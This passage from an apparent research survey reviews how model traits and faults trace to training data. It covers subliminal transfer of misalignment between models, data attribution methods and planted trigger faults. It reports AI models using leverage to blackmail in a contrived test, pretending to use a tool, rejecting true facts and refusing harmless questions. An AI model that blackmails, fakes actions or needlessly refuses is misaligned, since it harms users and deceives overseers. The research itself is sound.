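Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. The researchers deleted every output containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for students of aligned teachers. When the training data instead consisted of the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, the student gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time. This happened even though the researchers had filtered out wrong answers and anything suspicious, removing 56 percent of the teacher's output.

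In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) fixed the meaning of the training data in advance by having the teacher only paraphrase given sentences. Training on paraphrases by a teacher that preferred dolphins raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points when the sentences were neutral and by 18 when they insulted dolphins. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from hints that the filters missed. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and the experiment used a single model as both teacher and student.

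Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains how such transfer is possible. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let $\Delta_T$ be a small gradient step that the teacher takes to lower some loss $L_T$. Now give both networks an arbitrary input, and let $J$ be the matrix showing how much each output changes when each parameter moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its parameters change by

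$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{T}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly the same way unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs for the student's input. Since the teacher's step lowered $L_T$, the student's step then lowers it too, whatever the input was about. In a network with entirely separate parameters for owls and for numbers, training the teacher on owls would never change its outputs for numbers, so in this calculation subliminal learning happens because the parameters are shared.

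The theorem covers only a single small step and doesn't estimate the size of the effect. But it predicts that transfer depends on a common starting point, which is roughly what the experiments found. Among four GPT models, traits passed reliably between copies of the same model, and between different models only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting parameters.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. In two open models, an instruction such as "You love cats" changed the teacher's activity in much the same way as adding a single vector, and training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a closely aligned vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers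 eliminated nearly all of the transfer. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

This account also helps explain why preferences for some animals transferred in the earlier results and others did not. Blank and colleagues computed a vector for each of 16 animals. When adding an animal's vector did not change the model's stated preference at all, training on the teacher's numbers did not transfer the preference either. Vectors from one model were also of little use for predicting another model's outputs, which fits the failure of transfer between models. The main limitation is that they observed subliminal learning only under low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained the whole network. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism and also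 finds much weaker transfer across models.

### Gemini's inherited traits

Developers routinely train new models on the outputs of older ones, so inherited traits are a practical problem. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and compared them with the production models, which had gone through all the later stages of training. The two sets of models scored very similarly on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating. For these models, most safety-relevant behaviour seems to come from pretraining and SFT together. The team warned that this might not hold for other model families or later Gemini models.

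The obvious remedy is to delete SFT responses that show an unwanted trait, but in practice this worked "surprisingly poorly". To find out why, the team at Google DeepMind studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash:

- Negative emotion: the experimenters repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: the model summarised documents dated 2026, over 800 prompts, and the score was how often it doubted that the year really was 2026.
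- Blackmail: in a highly contrived scenario, the model came across information that it could use as leverage, and the score was how often it did so.

The team listed seven explanations for why a trait might survive filtering. These explanations imply different results when Flash trains on a new set of prompts answered by different teachers.

| Possible reason | What it means | Should the choice of teacher matter? |
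|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Mild examples slip past the filter and teach the stronger form | Yes |
| Subliminal learning | Unrelated data carries the trait between models with the same starting parameters | Yes, if the teacher shares them |
| Persona from pretraining | SFT data identifies the assistant as Gemini, and the model adopts what pretraining data associated with Gemini | Yes |
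| Persona from post-training | The remaining responses still fit best with an assistant that has the trait | Yes |
| Underspecification | The SFT prompts don't settle how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Little |
| Bad prompts | Certain prompts produce the trait even with perfect answers | Little |
| Locked in by pretraining | The trait appears after any SFT | No |

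To test these predictions, the team used a method it calls post-training diffing, which compares two training pipelines and combines parts of both. One pipeline produces a model with the trait, and the other produces a model without it. For the model without the trait, the team used Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data and made four datasets with the same prompts. One kept the original responses, which two other open models had written. The other three each used responses from a different model, either Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The team then trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each dataset.

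Flash still showed blackmail and date confusion when it trained on responses written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on the original Olmo responses to the same prompts. The difference must therefore come from the responses. The pattern was the same with Kimi and GLM, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of Olmo's data. Students generally scored higher on a trait when their teachers did, though not by a fixed amount. The teachers showed more date confusion than their students but less blackmail.

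Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Flash trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Olmo's prompts may do too little to determine this behaviour, or some of Gemini's SFT prompts may elicit frustrated responses that never occur on Olmo's. The team did not investigate the cause. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since Olmo's base model scored significantly lower on negative emotion than Gemini's when both trained on the Olmo data.

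Next the team looked for the responses that affected these behaviors. It first assigned each prompt a Gemini or Olmo response at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, while blackmail appeared at a lower share and its results were noisier. The team then chose subsets by content. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses involved roleplay, and in 734 at least one mentioned a date.

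Training on Gemini responses to the 540 roleplay prompts and Olmo responses to all the others was enough to produce blackmail, and swapping the two sources removed it. The same two experiments with the 734 date prompts produced and removed date confusion. But deleting either subset and keeping Gemini's responses to the rest hardly changed the corresponding trait.

For date confusion, none of the other subsets had more effect than their size would predict. Almost all of them affected the rate of blackmail. When Gemini supplied the responses, 89 prompts in which one of the models had refused a request from a safety dataset were enough to raise it. The team interprets this to mean that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to roleplay, and that this inclination transfers. An auditor who searched the data for threats or coercion would have had little reason to examine the roleplay.

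### Why deletion and replacement disagree

The contrast between deleting and replacing also appears in a replication with models that anyone can download. The teacher for blackmail, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, blackmails almost every time in a version of the scenario. The student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, initially did so about 5 percent of the time. Training it on Gemma's responses to 20,000 Olmo prompts raised its rate to 25.8 percent. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts left the rate almost unchanged, at 26.2 percent. Rewriting the responses to those prompts with a third model, which rarely blackmails, lowered it to 8.7 percent.

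Deletion tests whether the rest of the data would produce the trait by itself, while replacement tests whether the trait would survive if the student learned something else from those prompts. Both results can be right, as a simple model shows. Suppose a student's tendency to blackmail is a weighted average over its training examples, where a Gemini response counts as 1 and an Olmo response counts as 0. A roleplay example has 50 times the weight of any other because it is closer to the test.

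| Responses to 540 roleplay prompts | Responses to the other 9,460 | Resulting tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 1.00 |
| Deleted | Gemini | 1.00 |
| Olmo | Gemini | 0.26 |
| Gemini | Olmo | 0.74 |
| Deleted | Olmo | 0.00 |

Deleting the roleplay examples changes nothing because every remaining example points the same way, which is a form of overdetermination. Replacing them adds heavily weighted examples that point the other way. The multiplier of 50 is invented, and a real network doesn't compute a plain average, but the table has the same pattern as Google DeepMind's experiments.

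A successful replacement is therefore weaker evidence of where a trait came from than it seems. It removes Gemini's responses but also adds Olmo's, and the added responses may have caused the change. In the replication, an open Qwen model that denied about 44 percent of documented facts on topics censored in China answered the 20,000 Olmo prompts. A small Llama model that initially denied about 1 percent of such facts then trained on those answers. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 items as China-sensitive, and after their removal the student still denied about 35 percent. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers lowered the rate to about 5 percent. Those answers corrected the fault, but missing or dishonest answers about China can't have been its main source, since the data contained hardly any items on the topic.

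The run that used Gemini's responses only on the roleplay prompts is better evidence about origin, because it shows that those responses can produce blackmail in a dataset that otherwise doesn't. But the trait survived when those responses were deleted, so they are only one of several sources that can produce it on their own. The origin may not matter much to a developer who only wants to fix the next model, since supplying good answers on the right few hundred prompts worked at least partly in every case above where somebody tried it, while deletion did not.

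### Which explanation fits

The experiments narrow the list of seven but don't reduce it to one. Blackmail and date confusion vary with the teacher, so neither pretraining nor the Olmo prompts alone can explain these traits. Strict subliminal learning, which requires models to start from the same parameters, is also unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. But that requirement may not be absolute, since Cloud and colleagues found that networks with closely matched behaviour could also transmit traits.

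Traits that are less arbitrary than a love of owls seem to transfer between models more easily. *Imprinting* (2026) compared teachers trained to avoid harm with teachers trained to accept it, and had each teach a different task. With Qwen teachers, all three student models shifted towards their teacher's disposition. With Mistral teachers, the effect was weaker and depended on the pairing of teacher and student.

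That leaves simple generalisation and the persona explanations, which are hard to separate because both predict that filtering obvious examples will fail. If the student is simply generalising from mild traces, stricter filtering should eventually work. For negative emotion, the replication roughly doubled the number of deleted responses, from 1,011 to 1,988 of 20,000, but the average score only fell from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. This counts somewhat against simple generalisation, although milder traces may have remained. One persona explanation is that the student picks up the teacher's name, and with it everything the pretraining data said about that model. Removing every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names left the student just as gloomy, which is evidence against this explanation. Google DeepMind adds that its three traits behaved too differently to come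 from a single internal variable for "Gemini-ness". The student may still infer a persona from the style of the remaining responses, and the smooth rise of date confusion in the random mixtures is mild evidence for this.

Randomness in training complicates all these comparisons. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how far SFT moved a model's internal activity, and found that two runs were more than half that distance apart when they differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), deleting one example out of 1,200 and retraining moved one student's rate of unsafe behaviour from 8.8 to 27.8 percent, which the paper attributes to variation between seeds. In the replication, the blackmail rate without filtering ranged from 21 to 31 percent over three seeds,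 so the fall to 8.7 percent is probably real. Google DeepMind seems to have trained one model for each combination of responses, and presented the work as an informal update with preliminary results. The large effects of replacement are more trustworthy than the small differences between subsets.

Olmo 3 almost never recognised the opportunity for blackmail in the scenario, so its clean record probably reflects limited ability rather than good conduct. Flash trained on Olmo's responses usually recognised the opportunity, only slightly less often than when it was trained on other teachers' responses, but took it least often. This suggests that the replacement changed more than ability. But if Google DeepMind is right that the behaviour comes from an inclination to roleplay, the test may partly measure how readily a model plays along with an obviously fictional plot. The same model might act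 differently with a real company's email.

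## Methods that rank training data by influence, tested by retraining

Google DeepMind chose groups of prompts by content, swapped their responses, and found that roleplay and date prompts mattered. This method requires some idea of which groups to try. An auditor who has no such idea and must search hundreds of thousands of training examples can use data attribution to rank them by influence and decide which to examine first. Researchers check such rankings by retraining without the top-ranked examples, or by ranking data in which they already know the source.

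### A formula for leaving one example out

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every example in Tülu 3's SFT data would take about 940,000 training runs. An influence function avoids this by calculating how the trained parameters would shift if one example were given very slightly less weight, then scaling that shift up to a full removal.

Suppose training on $n$ examples has reached the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

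$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) \right]$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ this gives the existing network, and at $\epsilon = -1/n$ it gives the network trained without $z$. At any minimum the gradient of the expression in brackets is zero. If $\epsilon$ changes a little, the parameters have to move so that the gradient stays zero, and this fixes how they move:

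$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by $-1/n$ gives the shift in the parameters when $z$ is gone. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the loss on the query $z'$, the output under investigation, gives the predicted change in that loss:

$$L(z',\theta_{-z}) - L(z',\theta^*) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\theta^*)^{T} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

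A positive value means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on the query, so $z$ supported the output. The query's gradient shows which parameter changes would affect this output, and the training example's gradient shows the direction in which that example moves the parameters during training. The inverse Hessian accounts for how far the parameters would move if the example were removed. In directions where the loss curves steeply, the other examples constrain the parameters, so removing one example changes them little.

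The shared-weight example, in which training on 200 examples settled at $w = 2$, between A's answer of 1 and B's answer of 3, is simple enough to check. If each example's loss is half its squared error, a question from A has the gradient $2 - 1 = 1$, an example from B has the gradient $2 - 3 = -1$, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing one B example changes the loss on A's question by

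$$\frac{1}{200} \times 1 \times 1 \times (-1) = -0.005$$

Exact retraining gives a weight of $397/199$, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.49499, a change of −0.00501. The predicted change is off by a quarter of a percent. Every A example gets a score of +0.005, so the ranking also points to the right task as the source of the error. The effects of removing individual examples don't simply add up, so the prediction may be less accurate for large groups.

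### Where the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks usually violate both conditions, because developers seldom train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in some directions.

A flat direction is enough to break the formula. Replace the shared weight with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, so that the network answers $u + v$. Raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by the same amount changes no answer, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula has no value. The usual repair, called damping, adds a small number $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal. The prediction then becomes

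$$-0.005 \times \frac{2}{2+\lambda}$$

which is −0.0048 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and −0.0025 for $\lambda = 2$. Damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the existing parameters, so the formula now estimates the result of a different kind of retraining, one that stays close to the old network. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, interpret their scores with this in mind. They treat influence as a measure of how strongly the trained model responds when a sentence gets more weight, and not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

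### Approximating the Hessian

A separate problem is that the Hessian is too large to store or invert. For a model with 100 million parameters, it has $10^{16}$ entries. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three approximations. In their versions, a random projection compresses each gradient to far fewer numbers while roughly preserving how similar the gradients are. They also scaled every gradient to the same length so that a few examples with very large gradients wouldn't dominate the ranking.

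- GradSim replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which means it makes no correction for curvature. An example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's.
- TrackStar estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients themselves, by recording which of their components tend to be large together. It then reduces the weight of the components that dominate the queries.
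- K-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time. It treats a layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs as statistically independent, so two small matrices can stand in for one huge one. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full matrix has about 5.6 trillion entries and the two small ones have about 10 million between them.

GradSim takes by far the least compute because the other two need an extra pass over the training data to estimate the curvature. K-FAC is in theory the closest to the real Hessian. EK-FAC refines K-FAC by correcting some of its numbers with another pass, but this made little difference in these tests.

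### Following the training run

Trajectory-based methods don't assume that training reached a minimum. They take the steps of training as they happened and ask how the final network would differ if one example had been missing from one step. TracIn, the simplest of them, multiplies the query's gradient by the training example's gradient at each step that used the example, and adds up the results in proportion to the step size. Fuller versions also account for what later training does to the disturbance. If the network saw $z$ at step $s$ of $T$, the predicted change in the loss on the query is

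$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z',\theta_T)^{T} \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$. In the shared-weight example the Hessian is 1, so with a step size of 0.1 each later step shrinks the disturbance by a tenth. After 20 steps only 12 percent of it remains.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested predictions of influence by removing an example from a single training step and replaying the rest of training. They found that existing methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its past gradients. For Llama 3.2-1B, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning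 rate they tried. At the highest learning rate, the corrected method reached only 0.28. For a small image classifier, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.09 as the learning rate rose.

The predictions also got worse with more training after the step in question, because the small errors of each step accumulate. This makes the earliest data the hardest to trace when auditing models with a long training history. These methods also require a log of the batches and step sizes, which an outside auditor may not have.

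### Ranking data with a known source

A high score doesn't prove that an example taught the behaviour under investigation, because the example may share some other property with the query. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore built tests where they knew what the source should be. They split the training text into sentences with and without a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern. They trained one GPT-2-type model on all the text and another on only the sentences without the property, then tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences left out of the second model's training. Their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the word pieces that language models read.

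The four grammatical patterns came with pairs of test sentences that differ in very little, one correct and one not:

- "There are few cars" against "There are all cars" (existential "there").
- "The boy hurt himself" against "The boy hurt herself" (reflexives).
- "I'm not playing anymore" against "I'm playing anymore" (negative polarity items, words that need a negative context).
- "Which girls ran?" against "Which ran girls?" (wh-islands).

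A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Sindlinger and colleagues ran the attribution methods only on items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since these seem to depend on the removed sentences. They ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. They applied the same procedure to facts, using a general corpus and Wikipedia.

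| Property | Accuracy with all data (%) | Accuracy after filtering (%) | Share of top ten with the property, best method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | up to 51 |
| Wh-islands | 58.7 | 44.5 | up to 51 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 |
| Facts, general corpus | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 |

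With the largest training sets, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest, so correcting for curvature helps. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, found sentences with reflexives every time and matched the best influence method on wh-islands, but did worse on everything else.

Many of the top-ranked sentences outside that 30 percent were also relevant, but less obviously. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, yet it can help a model learn that "the boy" goes with "himself" and not "herself". When the models had trained on more text, the top-ranked sentences for reflexives included a much smaller share of direct examples and more of these indirectly relevant ones.

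For reflexives and negative polarity items, the ranking worked well only when it used the incorrect sentence as a contrast. An auditor investigating a known error often has both the wrong answer and the right one, but would still need to write a pair that differs only in the error. The study also used small models, one architecture and a single run for each setting.

### Facts that survive without their sentences

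In the test for facts, a model had to choose the right answer, such as the capital of Poland, from a list of candidates. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three phrasings of the question. Sindlinger and colleagues limited the test to facts whose two names occurred together at least ten times in the training text, which left 601 for the general corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia. For the facts the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the names, unless that name was very common. Accuracy fell by just 3.7 percentage points on the general corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia.

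These are net figures, and both models knew few facts to begin with. On the general corpus, 18.8 percent of 601 is about 113 facts. The filtered model lost 52 of these and got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. On Wikipedia, it lost 261 of about 660 and gained about 160. The models therefore lost 40 to 46 percent of the facts they had known, much more than the net fall in accuracy. Some gains came from removing wrong answers, such as Warsaw, which had competed with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other gains and losses may be chance, because the full and filtered models were trained on their data in different orders.

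Even so, removing the sentences that seem to teach the known facts left more than half of those facts intact. The filters surely missed some mentions, but the top-ranked sentences suggest another reason. For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's ten most influential sentences per query mentioned only one of the two names, and 19 percent mentioned both. Some mentioned neither but contained a phrase such as "capital of". A model can learn from such fragments that Paris is a likely answer to questions about French places, and that may be enough to answer correctly. Each fragment makes the answer slightly more likely, so no single sentence is its source, and removing any one changes almost nothing. A false answer learned in the same way would be just as hard to trace, and deleting a sentence that states it might not stop the model from giving it.

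Some odd results don't reflect how the model learned. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." often ranked highly, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length. This scaling gives a single name in a short fragment as much weight as a whole sentence.

Dai and colleagues provide causal evidence that models learn grammatical phenomena partly from sentences that don't directly show them. For each of 15 phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence, set aside the direct examples, and retrained without the 60,000 most influential of the rest. This lowered accuracy on the phenomenon more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary did, for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting parameters. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. In the full ranking, direct examples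 made up about a third of the top 60,000 sentences for one phenomenon and less than a fifth for each of the others.

The effects were also fairly specific. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 when another phenomenon's evidence was removed. Closely related phenomena affected one another more, as expected if they share evidence. An influence ranking can therefore find a large group of sentences that affects accuracy on a phenomenon, even when few of them would look relevant to a person.

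Repetition makes individual examples harder to find, even when each one states the fact directly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on documents describing functions that always return the same value. The functions were invented, so the model could not have learned their values in earlier training. The researchers varied how many documents described each function and measured what fraction of those documents the attribution methods ranked at the top. As the number of documents rose from 1 to 50, the fraction fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, an established method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding documents that resembled the question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. Keyword search performed well throughout because the functions had unique names.

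Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct next token. Its gradient is smaller than that of an alternative, the negative log-odds, by a factor of $1-p$:

$$\nabla\left(-\log p\right) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to that token's logit is only about a hundredth as large as it would be if the probability were near zero. The better a model has learned something, the less useful its gradient is for tracing where it learned it. Averaging gradients over a whole document further weakens the signal from the few tokens that matter.

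Using the log-odds and keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the fraction of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The new loss also helped on an existing set of real facts. Retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8 percent with the earlier loss and by 40 percent with the log-odds, averaged over eight runs. Some failures in earlier tests may therefore come from the methods and not from knowledge that is untraceable.

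### Choosing what to measure

An auditor also has to choose which quantity to measure for the behaviour. The usual choice is the loss on the whole response, but that mixes the error with everything else in the response. Li and colleagues found that different measures gave different rankings for an image classifier, and that the choice also matters in a language model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions after planting two kinds of fault, wrong answers and explanations that didn't match the question. Methods that measured the model's preference for a particular answer found the wrong answers well, scoring 0.64 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. For mismatched explanations, the explanation loss worked better. With GradSim, it scored 0.60, while the preference for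 the answer over its competitors scored 0.24.

They also planted a fault that appeared only when a trigger occurred in a certain context, and the fault appeared on about 81 percent of the prompts designed to set it off. TracIn scored 0.87 when it measured the answer token and 0.48 when it used the loss on the whole response. When they removed the tenth of the data that the better version ranked highest and retrained the model, the fault rate fell to about 5 percent and other answers hardly changed. Attribution can work very well when a fault has one concentrated source and the auditor measures the right thing. In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know whether the fault has one concentrated source, and may have no planted examples to show which measure works.

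Concept-based influence replaces the query's loss with a measure of the trait itself. This works because the first gradient in the formula can be that of any quantity that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as how strongly the network represents a concept internally. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Matthew Kowal and colleagues showed in *Concept Influence* (2026) that the standard loss mostly finds examples related to generic concepts in the query, while a concept-based measure finds the target trait more directly. The method could suit faults such as flattery or hostility, which appear in responses that share little wording. But it requires a reliable measure of the concept, because errors in identifying what the network represents would carry over into the data ranking.

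### Disagreement between methods and between runs

An auditor might trust a ranking of training examples more if several methods ranked the same examples highly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little, and the rankings from gradients and embeddings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two examples another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods used the same kind of information.

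Agreement was limited even among gradient methods. Scores with and without the Hessian had almost no average correlation, although one method's scores could predict well which example in a pair the other scored higher. The prediction test fits a separate weight for each query, and that weight can be negative, so the two methods may rank examples in opposite orders for some queries. Schoenegger and Roth did not test which rankings were correct. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data.

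Retraining is the obvious way to settle such disagreements, but its results vary too. Sindlinger and colleagues, citing work by Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), note that the measured effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to chance in retraining. In a large dataset, this effect can easily be smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data. To account for this, Dai and colleagues kept the starting parameters and the order of the data the same for each comparison and repeated it with five sets of starting parameters, while Yu and colleagues averaged over eight runs. Removing thousands of examples at once also makes the effect easier to separate from chance, but it no longer tests any single example.

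Removing influential examples sometimes has little effect, even when the order of the data is fixed. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models declined to answer questions that have no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select 2.5 percent of the supervised fine-tuning data, then either deleted those examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage declining changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did. The results were similar for refusals of unsafe requests.

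The contrast matches what Google DeepMind found with post-training diffing. Influence scores seem to have found prompts where the model is easy to change, which helps with repair but doesn't identify the original cause. Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5 percent of their data and saw clear effects, but they trained small models from scratch. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that may have already learned the same behaviour in pretraining.

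### Matching a fault to patterns in the data

The evidence so far suggests looking for what many training examples have in common rather than for a single example that caused the error. Murray and colleagues built two tools for this. The first, SURF, finds faults, starting from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a list of short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes several hundred prompts, each combining up to five of the prompt descriptions. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF then gives more weight in the next round to the descriptions that led to bad answers.

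When SURF searched Tülu 3 for unwarranted contradiction, 85 percent of the 75 prompts it produced led to a failure. The figure for unnecessary code was 47 percent. These percentages measure how well the search works, not how often ordinary users encounter the fault. SURF only needs to send prompts to a model, so Murray and colleagues could also use it on closed models. The second tool, TURF, needs the training data, and they used it on Tülu 3 in five steps.

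1. In advance, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. A program groups similar descriptions of prompts into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" end up together.
2. Given a faulty response, one judge model describes it in ten phrases without knowing which rule it broke. A second judge, which has the rule, selects the three phrases most responsible for the fault. A single judge with all the information tended to write unhelpful descriptions such as "didn't follow instructions".
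3. For each selected phrase, the program finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
4. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each cluster occurs among them.
5. It matches each description of the faulty prompt to its nearest cluster. The description whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

The suspected trigger for the unrequested code in Tülu 3 was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 for the 1,000 matches. TURF doesn't use gradients or examine the network. It finds a correlation in the training data, and because it relies on raw counts, a feature that is common throughout the data could score highly without being the trigger.

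A small group of examples can still stand out. Tülu 3 sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2. TURF connected this error to prompts asking who created an AI model, with a count of 212. Only 220 of the 940,000 SFT examples are about Tülu 3's identity. Those examples were correct, but the model overgeneralized from them, so an auditor looking for false statements would have missed them.

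Another fault is that Tülu 3 rejects some true facts. If someone asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may reply that he didn't. The likely source is a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. About 250 of them are questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and all the answers correctly reject the premise. The model seems to have learned to reject any question in that form.

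A simple keyword search is enough to trace some faults to the training data. Tülu 3 refuses many harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and such a search found several training examples that contain refusals to discuss the phone.

### Retraining to test the patterns

To test the explanation for why models reject true facts, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of the false-premise examples and different numbers of added examples that answer true questions correctly. The models rejected fewer true facts when trained with fewer false-premise examples or more of the added ones. They kept the intended skill, still rejecting more than 90 percent of false facts in every case. Leaving out the rest of the push-back dataset also lowered the rate at which they rejected true facts, so the fault depends partly on how separate groups of examples combine.

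Retraining gave an even clearer result for a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase follows such problems in more than 100,000 training examples. Models trained on the same problems with the phrase deleted never used it, so pretraining alone does not cause the habit. When the training data contained both versions, how often the models used the phrase varied with the mix.

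For other faults, Murray and colleagues changed the questions instead of the training data. One mathematics dataset contains many prompts written in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and 65 percent of its responses use a Python tool that Tülu 3 can't run. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions made the model pretend to use the tool 50 percent more often and lowered its accuracy. In another test, they reformatted 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction dataset. Tülu 3 gave much shorter answers and its accuracy dropped by 14 percent, while Qwen2, an unrelated model, barely changed. This is good evidence that the formatting triggers the fault and that something in Tülu 3's training is responsible, but weaker evidence about which dataset is, because nobody retrained the model without the suspected one.

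TURF also searched only the SFT data, although the faults appeared in the final model. The SFT data is a sensible place to search first, because later training stages generally didn't remove such habits, though they changed their strength in ways that Murray and colleagues could not predict. The false tool use, for example, persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics. But the retraining experiments did not include the full reinforcement-learning stages, so they can't show how much of a fault in the finished model comes from SFT. If a reward or pretraining caused a fault, the source would not be in the data that TURF searches, but TURF would still return the prompt feature with the highest count.

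## Reports of faults traced in deployed systems

Companies that run large models can search records that TURF can't, because they hold the rewards, the training outputs and the logs of what users received. A few have published accounts of how they traced a fault. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), about a model's habit that seems to have come from a reward.

### OpenAI's goblins

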